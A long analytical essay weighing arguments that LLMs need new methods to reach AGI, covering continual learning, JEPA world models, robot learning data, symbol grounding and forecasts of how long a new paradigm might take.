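A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and information moves only upwards through them. What the model computes about one word at layer 7 can't affect how it processes a later word at layer 4. This matters because the ideas in linear algebra build on each other. For example, an eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, but that definition makes no sense to someone who doesn't know how a matrix acts on a direction.

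Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 60 layers and needs ten of them to process each new idea. It could process the first idea by layer 10, use the result to process the second by layer 20, and finish the sixth at layer 60. No layers would be left for an idea that depended on all six. Familiar ideas don't need as many layers, because training has already built them into the weights and the model can recognise them almost at once.

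One reader objected that reasoning models write out their thoughts. Each token goes back in at the bottom layer, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 60,000 sequential steps instead of 60. The model could work out what a matrix is, write itself a clear explanation and use it from then on.

Byrnes replied that the explanation only adds to the textbooks in the prompt, which already contain clear explanations, and that the model has to make sense of its own notes from scratch each time it produces a token. He compares this to a woman who spends months learning the subject and then sends her notes back in time to her earlier self. Her earlier self would still need the months of study, because her understanding came from changes in her brain.

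The reader thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes that suited its own early layers, and to try another explanation when one didn't work. This would be messy and inefficient, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. The reader also doubted that a model would need such deep new learning to automate AI research, a field where it already knows most of the relevant ideas.

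A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so written notes capture only a small part of what happens inside the network. But good notes make hard ideas easier, and Byrnes hasn't ruled out that some could be good enough. Changes to the architecture could also help. A network that runs its data through the same layers more than once, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does, can take more steps before it produces each token.

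Nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment. The closest test used Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, which could write only trivial Python programs from examples in its prompt. Byrnes would predict this result, but Talkie is too weak a model to settle the question.

The proofs of 2026 are better evidence, and they count against Byrnes. In March, he could say that mathematicians hadn't yet seen LLMs come up with useful new concepts. But in October, a model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduced a completely new construction. Still, that was one new idea built on mathematics the model had already learned, while Byrnes's argument is about many new ideas, each built on earlier ones.

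Byrnes's view is hard to test against everyday work. Another reader asked whether he could have made the same argument ten years ago about programming tasks that take a person eight hours, which models can now do. Byrnes replied that such tasks involve no real learning for a model trained on two billion lines of code, as much as a person could read in a century without sleeping. That may be true, but it lets him attribute almost any success to what the model learned in training. An experiment that removed a subject from the training data would avoid this problem.

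### Adding weight updates

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the weights. Byrnes would count this as real continual learning, but he expects attempts to do it with LLMs to fall short.

The oldest difficulty is catastrophic interference. If a network learns French and then trains only on German, the corrections for German change the same weights that store its French. Networks can also lose plasticity, so earlier training makes them worse at learning new things. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that both problems shrink as models grow, partly because the corrections for different tasks overlap less in a larger network. Developers already train LLMs in several very different stages, which couldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

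According to the essay, models are weakest at building on what they have learned. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the old ones. LLMs can often learn a new task within a prompt, but there is no reliable way for them to apply what they learned to other tasks.

One way to store such lessons is a small add-on to the weights called a LoRA. Instead of changing a whole matrix of weights, W, training learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

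new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many.

Learning B and A normally takes many steps of gradient descent. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI introduced Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and produces the add-on almost instantly. The model can then use the document's contents without having them in the prompt. When a reader suggested this as a counterexample, Byrnes called it a cool idea but said it wasn't what he meant by continual learning. His distinction between information and understanding applies here, because storing a textbook in the weights quickly doesn't show that the model can build on it.

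Test-time training has produced clearer gains in problem solving. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT applied it to the ARC puzzles, where a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. For each puzzle, they made extra examples by transforming the given ones, for instance by rotating them, and briefly trained a LoRA on the results. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53% on the public puzzles, and the extra training improved accuracy as much as sixfold. This is strong evidence that changing the weights helps with unfamiliar problems. But each LoRA was used for only one puzzle, so the model did not accumulate what it learned from one puzzle to the next.

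Other methods aim to make lasting changes to the model. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has trained its Composer model on data from users' sessions, updating it as often as every five hours. Nested Learning divides a model's memory into blocks that change at different speeds, so that some can learn new material quickly while others retain established knowledge.

The remaining obstacle is knowing what to learn. When an agent finishes a week of work, it is often unclear which of its decisions were good, and training on everything it did can make it worse. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, however, argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than most people assume. Companies can also use a slower substitute, training each new model on the best work of the previous one, so that the series learns from experience even though no single model does.

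### How much language a learner needs

A better learning algorithm should need less data, and children seem to show that one is possible. A child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13. DeepSeek-V4 trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, over 200,000 times as much.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn from the amount of language a child encounters. Entrants in the main contest could train on no more than 100 million words, though in the first year they could go through them as often as they liked. On the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding, the best entries, which used an improved transformer design, beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood more closely by starting with simple sentences, but this mostly didn't help.

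The results suggest that a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn grammar. Most of DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens go towards things no child knows, such as organic chemistry, tax law and dozens of languages, so comparing the totals exaggerates how inefficient LLMs are. But the small models still do worse than people on many tests, and a four-year-old who speaks fluently has heard fewer than 30 million words. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, so some of their advantage may come from their experience rather than their learning algorithm.

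### ARC-AGI and learning in unfamiliar settings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a model shows little intelligence by memorising a subject. The original puzzles used static grids, while ARC-AGI-3 uses games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

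GPT-6 Astra's score on these games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. The weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from letting the model build on its earlier reasoning. Byrnes's critics said written reasoning would allow this kind of learning, and the result shows that a model with fixed weights can adapt to an unfamiliar setting.

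Byrnes can still object that a game's rules fit on a page or so, while the knowledge an expert builds up over 20 years does not. He argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that benchmarks hide how far LLMs fall short at planning and carrying out long projects on their own. The planned ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test open-ended innovation, which should come closer to the abilities he describes.

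### Adding symbols and rules

Some critics of LLMs would combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. Researchers call the combination neurosymbolic AI.

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks have trouble with rules that apply to every input. In his best-known example, a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. When given an odd number, it still puts a 0 at the end. A program with the rule "output x, whatever x is" can't make this mistake. Marcus therefore wants systems with built-in variables and rules, and he counts an LLM that writes and runs code as a step in that direction. Alpöge's proof would also fit, since Claude helped find the ideas and Lean, a symbolic program, checked them.

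Chollet favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns each example into the right answer. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so the computer uses a neural network to choose which to try first.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far the symbolic half could get alone. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network and searches for programs that describe a puzzle as briefly as possible. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, better than either part on its own. But AlexNot solves few puzzles alone, and Case and Danger don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

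Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, makes the most ambitious claim for the approach. He told Transformer that an LLM is like a dense net, which always has small holes however tight the weave. He thinks people have new ideas by constantly revising a graph of concepts, while an LLM can only recombine what its fixed weights contain. His company, Unreasonable Labs, connects an LLM to a symbolic system that can revise its concepts after training. An engineer asked the combined system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the company says it produced a successful design based on butterfly wing scales. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar. Scientists had been publishing papers on structures modelled on butterfly wings for decades.

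## Learning from video and from robot bodies

Like Byrnes, Yann LeCun thinks LLMs won't lead to AGI. Byrnes blames the learning algorithm, but LeCun also blames the training data. He argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world, so machines will have to learn it by watching video and taking actions.

### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun often compares the text that trains an LLM with what a small child sees. 凤凰网 reported a recent version in November 2026:

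- An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that comes to 60 to 90 terabytes.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child's brain has received about 115 terabytes.

LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. In a keynote translated in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲：「预测像素」是伪命题，JEPA 也并非凭空而来*, he added that a person would need about 400,000 years to read that much text.

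The multiplication is right, but the rate of 2 megabytes a second is uncertain. LeCun assumes that the two optic nerves together have 2 million fibres, each carrying one byte a second. A study of guinea pig retinas, described in Live Science, implies about 10 million bits a second for each human eye, or 2.5 megabytes a second for both. *The restless brain*, a review, estimates that 1 million bits a second leave the retina and only 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, found that about 10 bits a second affect what people do.

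| Where the information is counted | Rate | Total over 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, LeCun's figure | 2 megabytes a second | 115 terabytes |
| Optic nerves, scaled up from guinea pigs | 2.5 megabytes a second | 144 terabytes |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million bits a second | 7.2 terabytes |
| Reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 bits a second | 72 gigabytes |
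| Affecting behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 bits a second | 72 megabytes |

The child's total therefore varies by a factor of more than a million, depending on where one counts.

### How much of the data is useful

A byte measures storage space, which is different from how much a learner can gain. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes. Video is extremely repetitive because each frame is nearly the same as the one before. An uncompressed high-definition film takes about 1.2 billion bits a second, yet a streaming service can send it at about 5 million, 240 times fewer, and most viewers won't notice. Text shrinks much less. At Chinchilla's loss of 2.8 bits per token, 90 terabytes of text would compress to about 10. (The retina removes some of the repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve, so the gap is smaller for a child's eyes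 than for film.)

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second comes from tasks with a clear result. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or about 18 a second. The rate for reading is higher, at 28 to 45 bits a second. A person who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would accumulate less than 4 gigabytes.

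These measurements leave out anything that doesn't change the result of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of pressing a key slightly harder, which isn't counted because the same letter appears. A child might therefore learn a lot by sight that such tests would miss. Zheng and Meister doubt this, citing experiments in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes partly rewired kittens' visual cortex. The stripes covered only 40 of 180 degrees of tilt, so the kittens learned log₂(180/40), or about two bits. That may be a fair count for the tilt of lines, but it doesn't measure how much a child learns from watching cups fall and doors open.

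If the useful input is this small, the comparison is no longer an argument for training on video. A four-year-old would have learned to walk, talk and stack bricks from a tiny fraction of the information in an LLM's training text. That would be a reason to look for a better learning algorithm, as Byrnes does.

People who are blind from birth receive almost none of LeCun's 115 terabytes, yet they grow up to be lawyers, programmers and scientists. General intelligence evidently doesn't need vision, though it might still need some physical experience, since blind people have touch, hearing and a body to move around in.

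LeCun's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because leading models now train on images, audio and video as well as text, and all of these belong to human digital culture. A supporter of the data-led view could accept the arithmetic and argue for training on more video. LeCun would answer that today's methods can't learn properly from it.

### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

An LLM can give a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next, but no program can list every possible next frame of a video. Much of what changes between frames is also unpredictable. LeCun's example is a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame contains no information about either. A model that has to predict pixels will waste computation on details like the exact position of every leaf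 on a tree.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the missing part. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that LeCun helped to build at Meta. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a video clip, y, and hides patches of it to make an incomplete clip, x.
2. A network called the encoder, E, turns x into lists of numbers that summarise the visible patches. These lists are the encoding.
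3. A second network, the predictor, P, takes this encoding and the positions of the hidden patches, Δ, and predicts the encoding of what is hidden.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, Ē, encodes the complete clip, which gives the right answer for the hidden patches.
5. Gradient descent adjusts E and P to bring the prediction closer to that answer.

The loss is

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

The bars mean that the program adds up the sizes of the differences between the two lists. If an encoding had only two numbers, and the predictor gave (3.2, 1.0) when the answer was (3.0, 1.5), the loss would be 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The letters "sg" stand for stop-gradient, which means training treats the answer as fixed and adjusts only the prediction.

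Without a safeguard, the encoder could end up giving the same numbers for every video. The predictor would then always be right and the loss would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 prevents it with the stop-gradient and the slow copy. The copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights, so a change to the encoder can't immediately make the answers easier to predict.

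A newer method adds a penalty instead. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses it for a robot, with this loss averaged over the training data:

‖P(E(oₖ), g(aₖ)) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

Here oₖ is what the robot observes at step k, aₖ is its action and g encodes the action. R is the penalty that stops the encodings from becoming identical, and λ is its weight. A constant encoding would make the first term zero, but the penalty would keep the total loss high.

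The encoder learns which details to keep before anyone knows what the robot will have to do. If it discards a detail that the task depends on, the planner can't take that detail into account.

### Planning with a photograph

A model that predicts video still can't control anything, because it doesn't know what a robot's actions do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on recordings of a robot arm, including how the arm moved. Someone then gives the system a photograph of the desired result, and a planner looks for actions that minimise

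‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where a₁ to a_T are the actions, s is the arm's position, z is the encoding of the current camera image and z_g is the encoding of the photograph. In the main speed test, the planner looked one action ahead. It tried 800 random actions, kept those whose predicted results were closest to the goal, and drew new ones similar to them. After ten rounds of this, the arm made one move of at most about 13 centimetres, took a new picture and planned again.

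V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, while the new predictor learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Assran and colleagues tried the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by copying demonstrations, and ran ten trials of each task. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
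|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 10% | 65% |

These results show that training on people's videos can greatly reduce the robot data a system needs. But for the last two tasks, people had to supply photographs of intermediate steps, such as the gripper holding the cup. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. Planning further ahead was difficult because each prediction builds on the errors of the last and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

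The results also count against LeCun's arithmetic. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet a four-year-old is much better at handling cups. The footage came from other people's cameras and was processed at low resolution, but there was no shortage of it. When Assran and colleagues increased the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy at recognising actions and objects rose by only one percentage point.

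### Scaling up robot data

V-JEPA 2's successor tests whether bigger models and more robot data will help. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, for a total of 15,022 hours of video. This is about as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion weights on top of a frozen V-JEPA encoder and fitted a scaling law:

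L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

L is the average error when the model predicts nine steps ahead, C is the training computation in FLOPs, and E is now the error that would remain no matter how large C became. In an ordinary scaling law the exponent is constant, but here it changes with C, so the curve can bend. This curve, fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights, predicted the errors of the two larger models on real robot video to within about 0.0006, while the ordinary law was off by 0.0020.

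In a simulated kitchen, abilities appeared in a sensible order as training computation increased. Moving the arm to a target took about 10²⁰ FLOPs of training, and doing it while holding an object took three times as many. The models learned to get around an obstacle between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, and to push an object towards a target only above roughly 10²². The last two tasks also required a change in training. At first, the models practised predicting only two steps ahead, and small models often beat large ones at avoiding obstacles. After they practised predicting ten steps ahead, performance rose with computation.

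Given a single photograph of the desired result, the largest model used a real robot arm to grasp objects in 67% of trials, lift them in 50% and move them to a new place in 27%. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's partly because the model had to work out the intermediate steps itself. π₀.₅, which takes written instructions, succeeded in 53% of trials on the last task but never on the lifting task. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the systems directly, because they were trained and given their goals in different ways.

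Under the scaling law, prediction error falls steadily, but it is already close to the estimated floor for the current data and training method, so larger models alone won't lower it much. Switching to longer predictions lowered the floor, which suggests that better training could still help.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the encoder, the predictor and a component that proposes actions together. Compared with earlier JEPA systems, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve contact with objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on longer tasks, and it planned 32 times faster. Long tasks are still the weak point, and they are the problem LeCun most needs to solve if world models are to plan both projects and arm movements.

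### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which is building world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The company has raised $1.03 billion. Transformer reports that AMI Labs had no plans for revenue and hopes its models will eventually also handle cause and effect outside the physical world. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise money.

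AMI Labs has so far offered more arguments than demonstrations. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA came from Meta and its academic partners. According to the headline summary of 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, an AMI Labs researcher told a conference in July that JEPA has a structural advantage over models that generate images. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models are still brittle.

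### World models that generate images

Most other companies that build world models do generate pixels. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a photorealistic scene that a person or an AI agent can move around in. Transformer reports that agents can spend only a few minutes in these scenes, where they can walk and jump but do little else. World Labs, a rival startup, says that such models show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city can look perfect from the air but become incoherent when someone drives through it. The models trained on New York driving directions had a similar fault.

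Assran and colleagues compared the two approaches by also using Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to control the robot arm. Cosmos had been trained on 20 million hours of video and took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, although it evaluated ten times as many possibilities. Cosmos failed every trial of picking up a cup and moving it, whereas V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials in the same laboratory. The JEPA team ran this test and had to adapt Cosmos to a task it hadn't done before, so Cosmos's own developers might have got better results. The difference in speed is less likely to be due to how the team adapted Cosmos, because generating a whole video for every possible action takes a lot of computation.

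JEPA has a weakness too: V-JEPA 2's predictor gives one answer even when several outcomes are possible, as when a glass near the edge of a table might or might not fall. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, describes a variant that represents several possible futures, but researchers have studied it only in theory and on toy problems. Unlike JEPA's encodings, generated worlds are something people can look at and other AI agents can practise in, which makes them a natural tool for the lab-led pathway. They are still at an early stage, and the head of Odyssey, another startup in the field, compares current world models to GPT-2.

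### Whether words need a body

Some critics of LLMs think text has a more basic problem than its limited supply. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary alone. Every definition would lead to more symbols, with nothing to connect them to the world. He called this the symbol grounding problem and argued that at least some words must get their meaning through the senses.

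In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a stick or a bear.

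A current chatbot would have some suggestions, because it has read many descriptions of sticks, ropes and bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot is only repeating the advice of people who have handled sticks. That may be true, but most people's knowledge of how to deal with bears is also second-hand. The advice can work whether or not the chatbot means anything by it, and most definitions of AGI are concerned with whether it works.

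Harnad still holds that LLMs lack grounding. *Language writ large*, his discussion of ChatGPT, suggests that some of their apparent understanding comes from constraints built into human language, which show up only in huge amounts of text. Other researchers have studied the question experimentally. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that if grounding matters, people's concepts should differ measurably from those of models trained only on text.

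The main test uses ratings that psychologists have collected for thousands of words. For example, people rate from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience "thunder" by hearing it, or how much they use their hands with a "hammer". Other ratings include how pleasant or exciting a word is. Researchers give a model the same instructions and compare its answers with people's.

Xu and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2025. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), the models agreed closely with people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, and less well on those that do. An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that text was enough for features such as emotion and how easily people can picture something. It also suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts, so a model may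 not need a whole body. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome such comparisons as a way to find out how much people themselves learn from language.

This pattern is roughly what Harnad would predict, but training can narrow the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which models improved substantially after training on some of the human ratings. The ratings contain very little information about the world, so the models had probably already learned much of what they needed from text but weren't using it well. An earlier study recovered part of the structure of human colour perception from text alone.

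*The Grounding Gap* examines abstract concepts, for which text might seem sufficient. It repeated, with 21 models, two experiments in which people had listed the properties of concepts, and found a large and consistent difference in how people and models ground abstract concepts. The study also found features inside two Gemma models that related to the senses, internal states and social life. The models evidently represent these things, though they use the representations differently from people.

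None of these experiments shows that the differences make a model worse at intellectual work. A model could misjudge how much people use their hands when hammering and still prove the Unique Games Conjecture.

### Robots that start from language models

Robots are a harder test, because a robot that misunderstands the physical world will drop things. LeCun often cites Moravec's paradox, from 1988, which is that computers can solve difficult integrals and play chess but struggle with things any animal can do. He points out that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load a dishwasher the first time someone asks, and that no robot can do the same.

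LeCun thinks language models are the wrong starting point for robots, but some developers use them. π₀.₅ and a similar model, π₀-FAST, build on networks first trained on images and text. Both beat the largest RoboJEPA model at moving an object to a new place, the hardest of the three tasks in the RoboJEPA tests. They did much worse at the easier tasks, and grasped objects in only 5% and 22% of trials. Zholus and colleagues suspect the cause is the robot recordings, which mostly show arms picking things up and putting them elsewhere, and seldom mention lifting. If so, the failures come from gaps in the robot data and don't show that language is a bad place to start.

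Long jobs would be difficult even for a much more reliable robot. A robot that succeeded at each step 96% of the time would finish a ten-step job without a mistake only 66% of the time.

The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that robots need data about bodies, some of which text-trained models lack. None of the robot experiments tested the stronger claim that acting in the world also improves desk work. Language models can now finish software projects that take a skilled person a day or more, without any practice in handling physical objects.

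### Fifty hours at the wheel

LeCun's favourite evidence that AI is missing an ingredient is how quickly people learn to drive. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. In his September keynote he said about 20 hours. Florida requires 50 hours of practice, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's 200 million miles are more than 130,000 times that distance.

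That ratio exaggerates the gap because the two totals measure different things. After 50 hours, a teenager has only the minimum skill needed for a licence and will keep learning for years. Waymo aims to be safer than an experienced driver, and much of its mileage comes from cars that were already carrying passengers with no one at the wheel. LeCun adds that the most capable self-driving cars rely heavily on hand-designed components, so their record isn't a pure test of learning from data. Even if Waymo had needed only 1% of those miles, it would still have used over 1,000 times as much practice as the teenager.

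The teenager also has nearly 90,000 waking hours of earlier experience, including thousands as a passenger, so learning to drive is more like post-training than pretraining. V-JEPA 2 was trained in a similar way, first on over a million hours of general video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings, slightly more than the driving practice Florida requires of a learner. It could then move a cup in four out of five trials, guided by photographs. Watching for a long time reduces the practice a machine needs, but the teenager learns far more from much less watching.

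## How much a change of method would delay AGI

Doubting that LLMs can become AGI is a reason to expect a long delay only if the missing method will take a long time to find and develop. Many people with this doubt conclude that AGI must be a long way off, but even if LeCun and Byrnes are right that current methods lack something important, somebody could find it next year.

### Estimating the wait from a method's age

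In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs won't be enough, and asks how much existing technology researchers would have to abandon to reach AGI. He arranges the discoveries behind today's models as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, networks with several layers from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010 and the transformer from 2017. Chatbots trained on human ratings followed in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024.

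Alexander expects AGI to share much of its method with current AI. The brain is itself a neural network, and he thinks deep learning is a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. He reads LeCun as saying that the first AGI may well use deep learning without being an LLM, and Marcus as wanting to combine deep learning with something else. On this reading, the critics think AGI needs one more advance about as big as the transformer, or perhaps as big as deep learning.

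To estimate how long that might take, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. His figures fit this formula:

chance of an equally large advance within t years = t / (T + t)

The formula assumes that today is equally likely to be any point in the method's time as the leading one. If the method has led for T years and will lead for L years in total, a successor arrives within the next t years only if L is at most T + t. In that case, at least T/(T + t) of the method's time in the lead has already passed. The chance of being that far along is 1 − T/(T + t), or t/(T + t).

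The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally large advance is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which was 16 years old, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within 16. Alexander points out that many people expect LLMs alone to reach AGI in about the same three to five years.

A new method would also need time to develop. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large data centres now exist. He expects companies to avoid risky alternatives while LLMs keep improving. He thinks that if progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, then continue from where LLMs left off.

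Transformer reports that even the companies scaling the hardest are privately looking for alternatives, and that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. This search could shorten the delay, but it also makes Alexander's "few months" look optimistic, because if a successor were easy to pick out from existing proposals, a company might have backed it by now.

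### Problems with the rule

The result depends heavily on which event starts the clock.

| Starting event | Age in 2026 | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Years until the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% | 2 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% | 9 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% | 16 |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% | 59 |

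A forecaster can't choose a row without knowing how big the missing advance is, and critics and supporters of LLMs disagree about its size. Someone who thinks the whole approach to learning is wrong could reasonably start from 1967.

Alexander also chose his landmarks with hindsight, picking the ideas that turned out to lead to LLMs. Few people could have known in 2017 that the transformer would be one of them. The next landmark might likewise already have been published in a paper that hardly anyone has noticed.

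The list itself provides a small test. Networks with several layers were nine years old in 1976, as the transformer is now, so the rule would have given a 50% chance of an equally large advance by 1985. The next item on the list came in 2010, after 34 years. The rule allows for waits that long about one time in five, so this doesn't refute it, but the same starting age can clearly precede a wait of decades. (Much of that wait was for faster computers, which are less likely to be the obstacle now.)

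One objection is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each advance should take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances about the same. Because AI research has grown unusually fast and AI systems are starting to contribute to it, he treats the rule as an upper limit on the wait. That is plausible if the extra effort goes into finding new methods, but if most of it goes into improving LLMs, the search for a replacement may not have sped up nearly as much.

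The most serious problem is that the rule estimates when the next big advance will come, and AGI might need more than one. Suppose it needs two advances the size of the transformer, that researchers can look for both at once, and that finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the other. The chance of finding both within three years is 25% × 25%, or about 6%. The wait for a 50% chance rises from nine years to about 22. It would be longer if researchers had to find the first advance before starting on the second.

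An invented example shows how much this affects a forecast. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within five years if current methods are enough. If one advance is missing, developers need two years to build on it, so it has to arrive within three years, which the forecaster gives a 25% chance. A forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely should put the chance of AGI within five years at about 38%. That falls to 25% if the forecaster is sure that one advance is missing, and to 6% if the forecaster is sure that two are. The need for a single new idea is therefore a weak reason to expect a delay of decades, but the need for several would be a strong one.

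### What Byrnes's estimates rest on

Byrnes expects a longer wait, followed by much faster progress. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he wrote that the next method was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but that nobody really knows. He doubted it would arrive in less than five years because current research still had so far to go. But he didn't rule that out, since LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and a new method wouldn't have to wait for huge data centres or a new generation of trained experts. He also allowed for 25 years or more because valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a very long time.

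This range is a personal judgement, but its long end is consistent with Alexander's rule. The rule gives a 26% chance of waiting more than 25 years for another advance like the transformer, and a 39% chance for one like deep learning.

Byrnes's estimate of the computation needed is more unusual. He thinks the next method could reach human level with a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs used to train GPT-4. Training Talkie, the model that can barely write a line of Python, took about the same amount. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second could do this much computation in about eight months, and ten such chips could do it in just over three weeks. Byrnes thinks one gaming chip would be enough, but he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

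Byrnes bases this mainly on his views about what computations the brain performs. He also notes that LSTMs and transformers follow different scaling curves, so the curves for LLMs may not apply to whatever comes next. That's true, but it doesn't show that the next curve will be so much better. The transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM was 352-fold at the largest scale, and Byrnes's claim requires an even greater saving from a system that is also far more capable than GPT-4.

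Byrnes's most consequential estimate is that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs develop into superintelligence, assumes this research will take millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the transition could take two years at most and might happen within a single training run.

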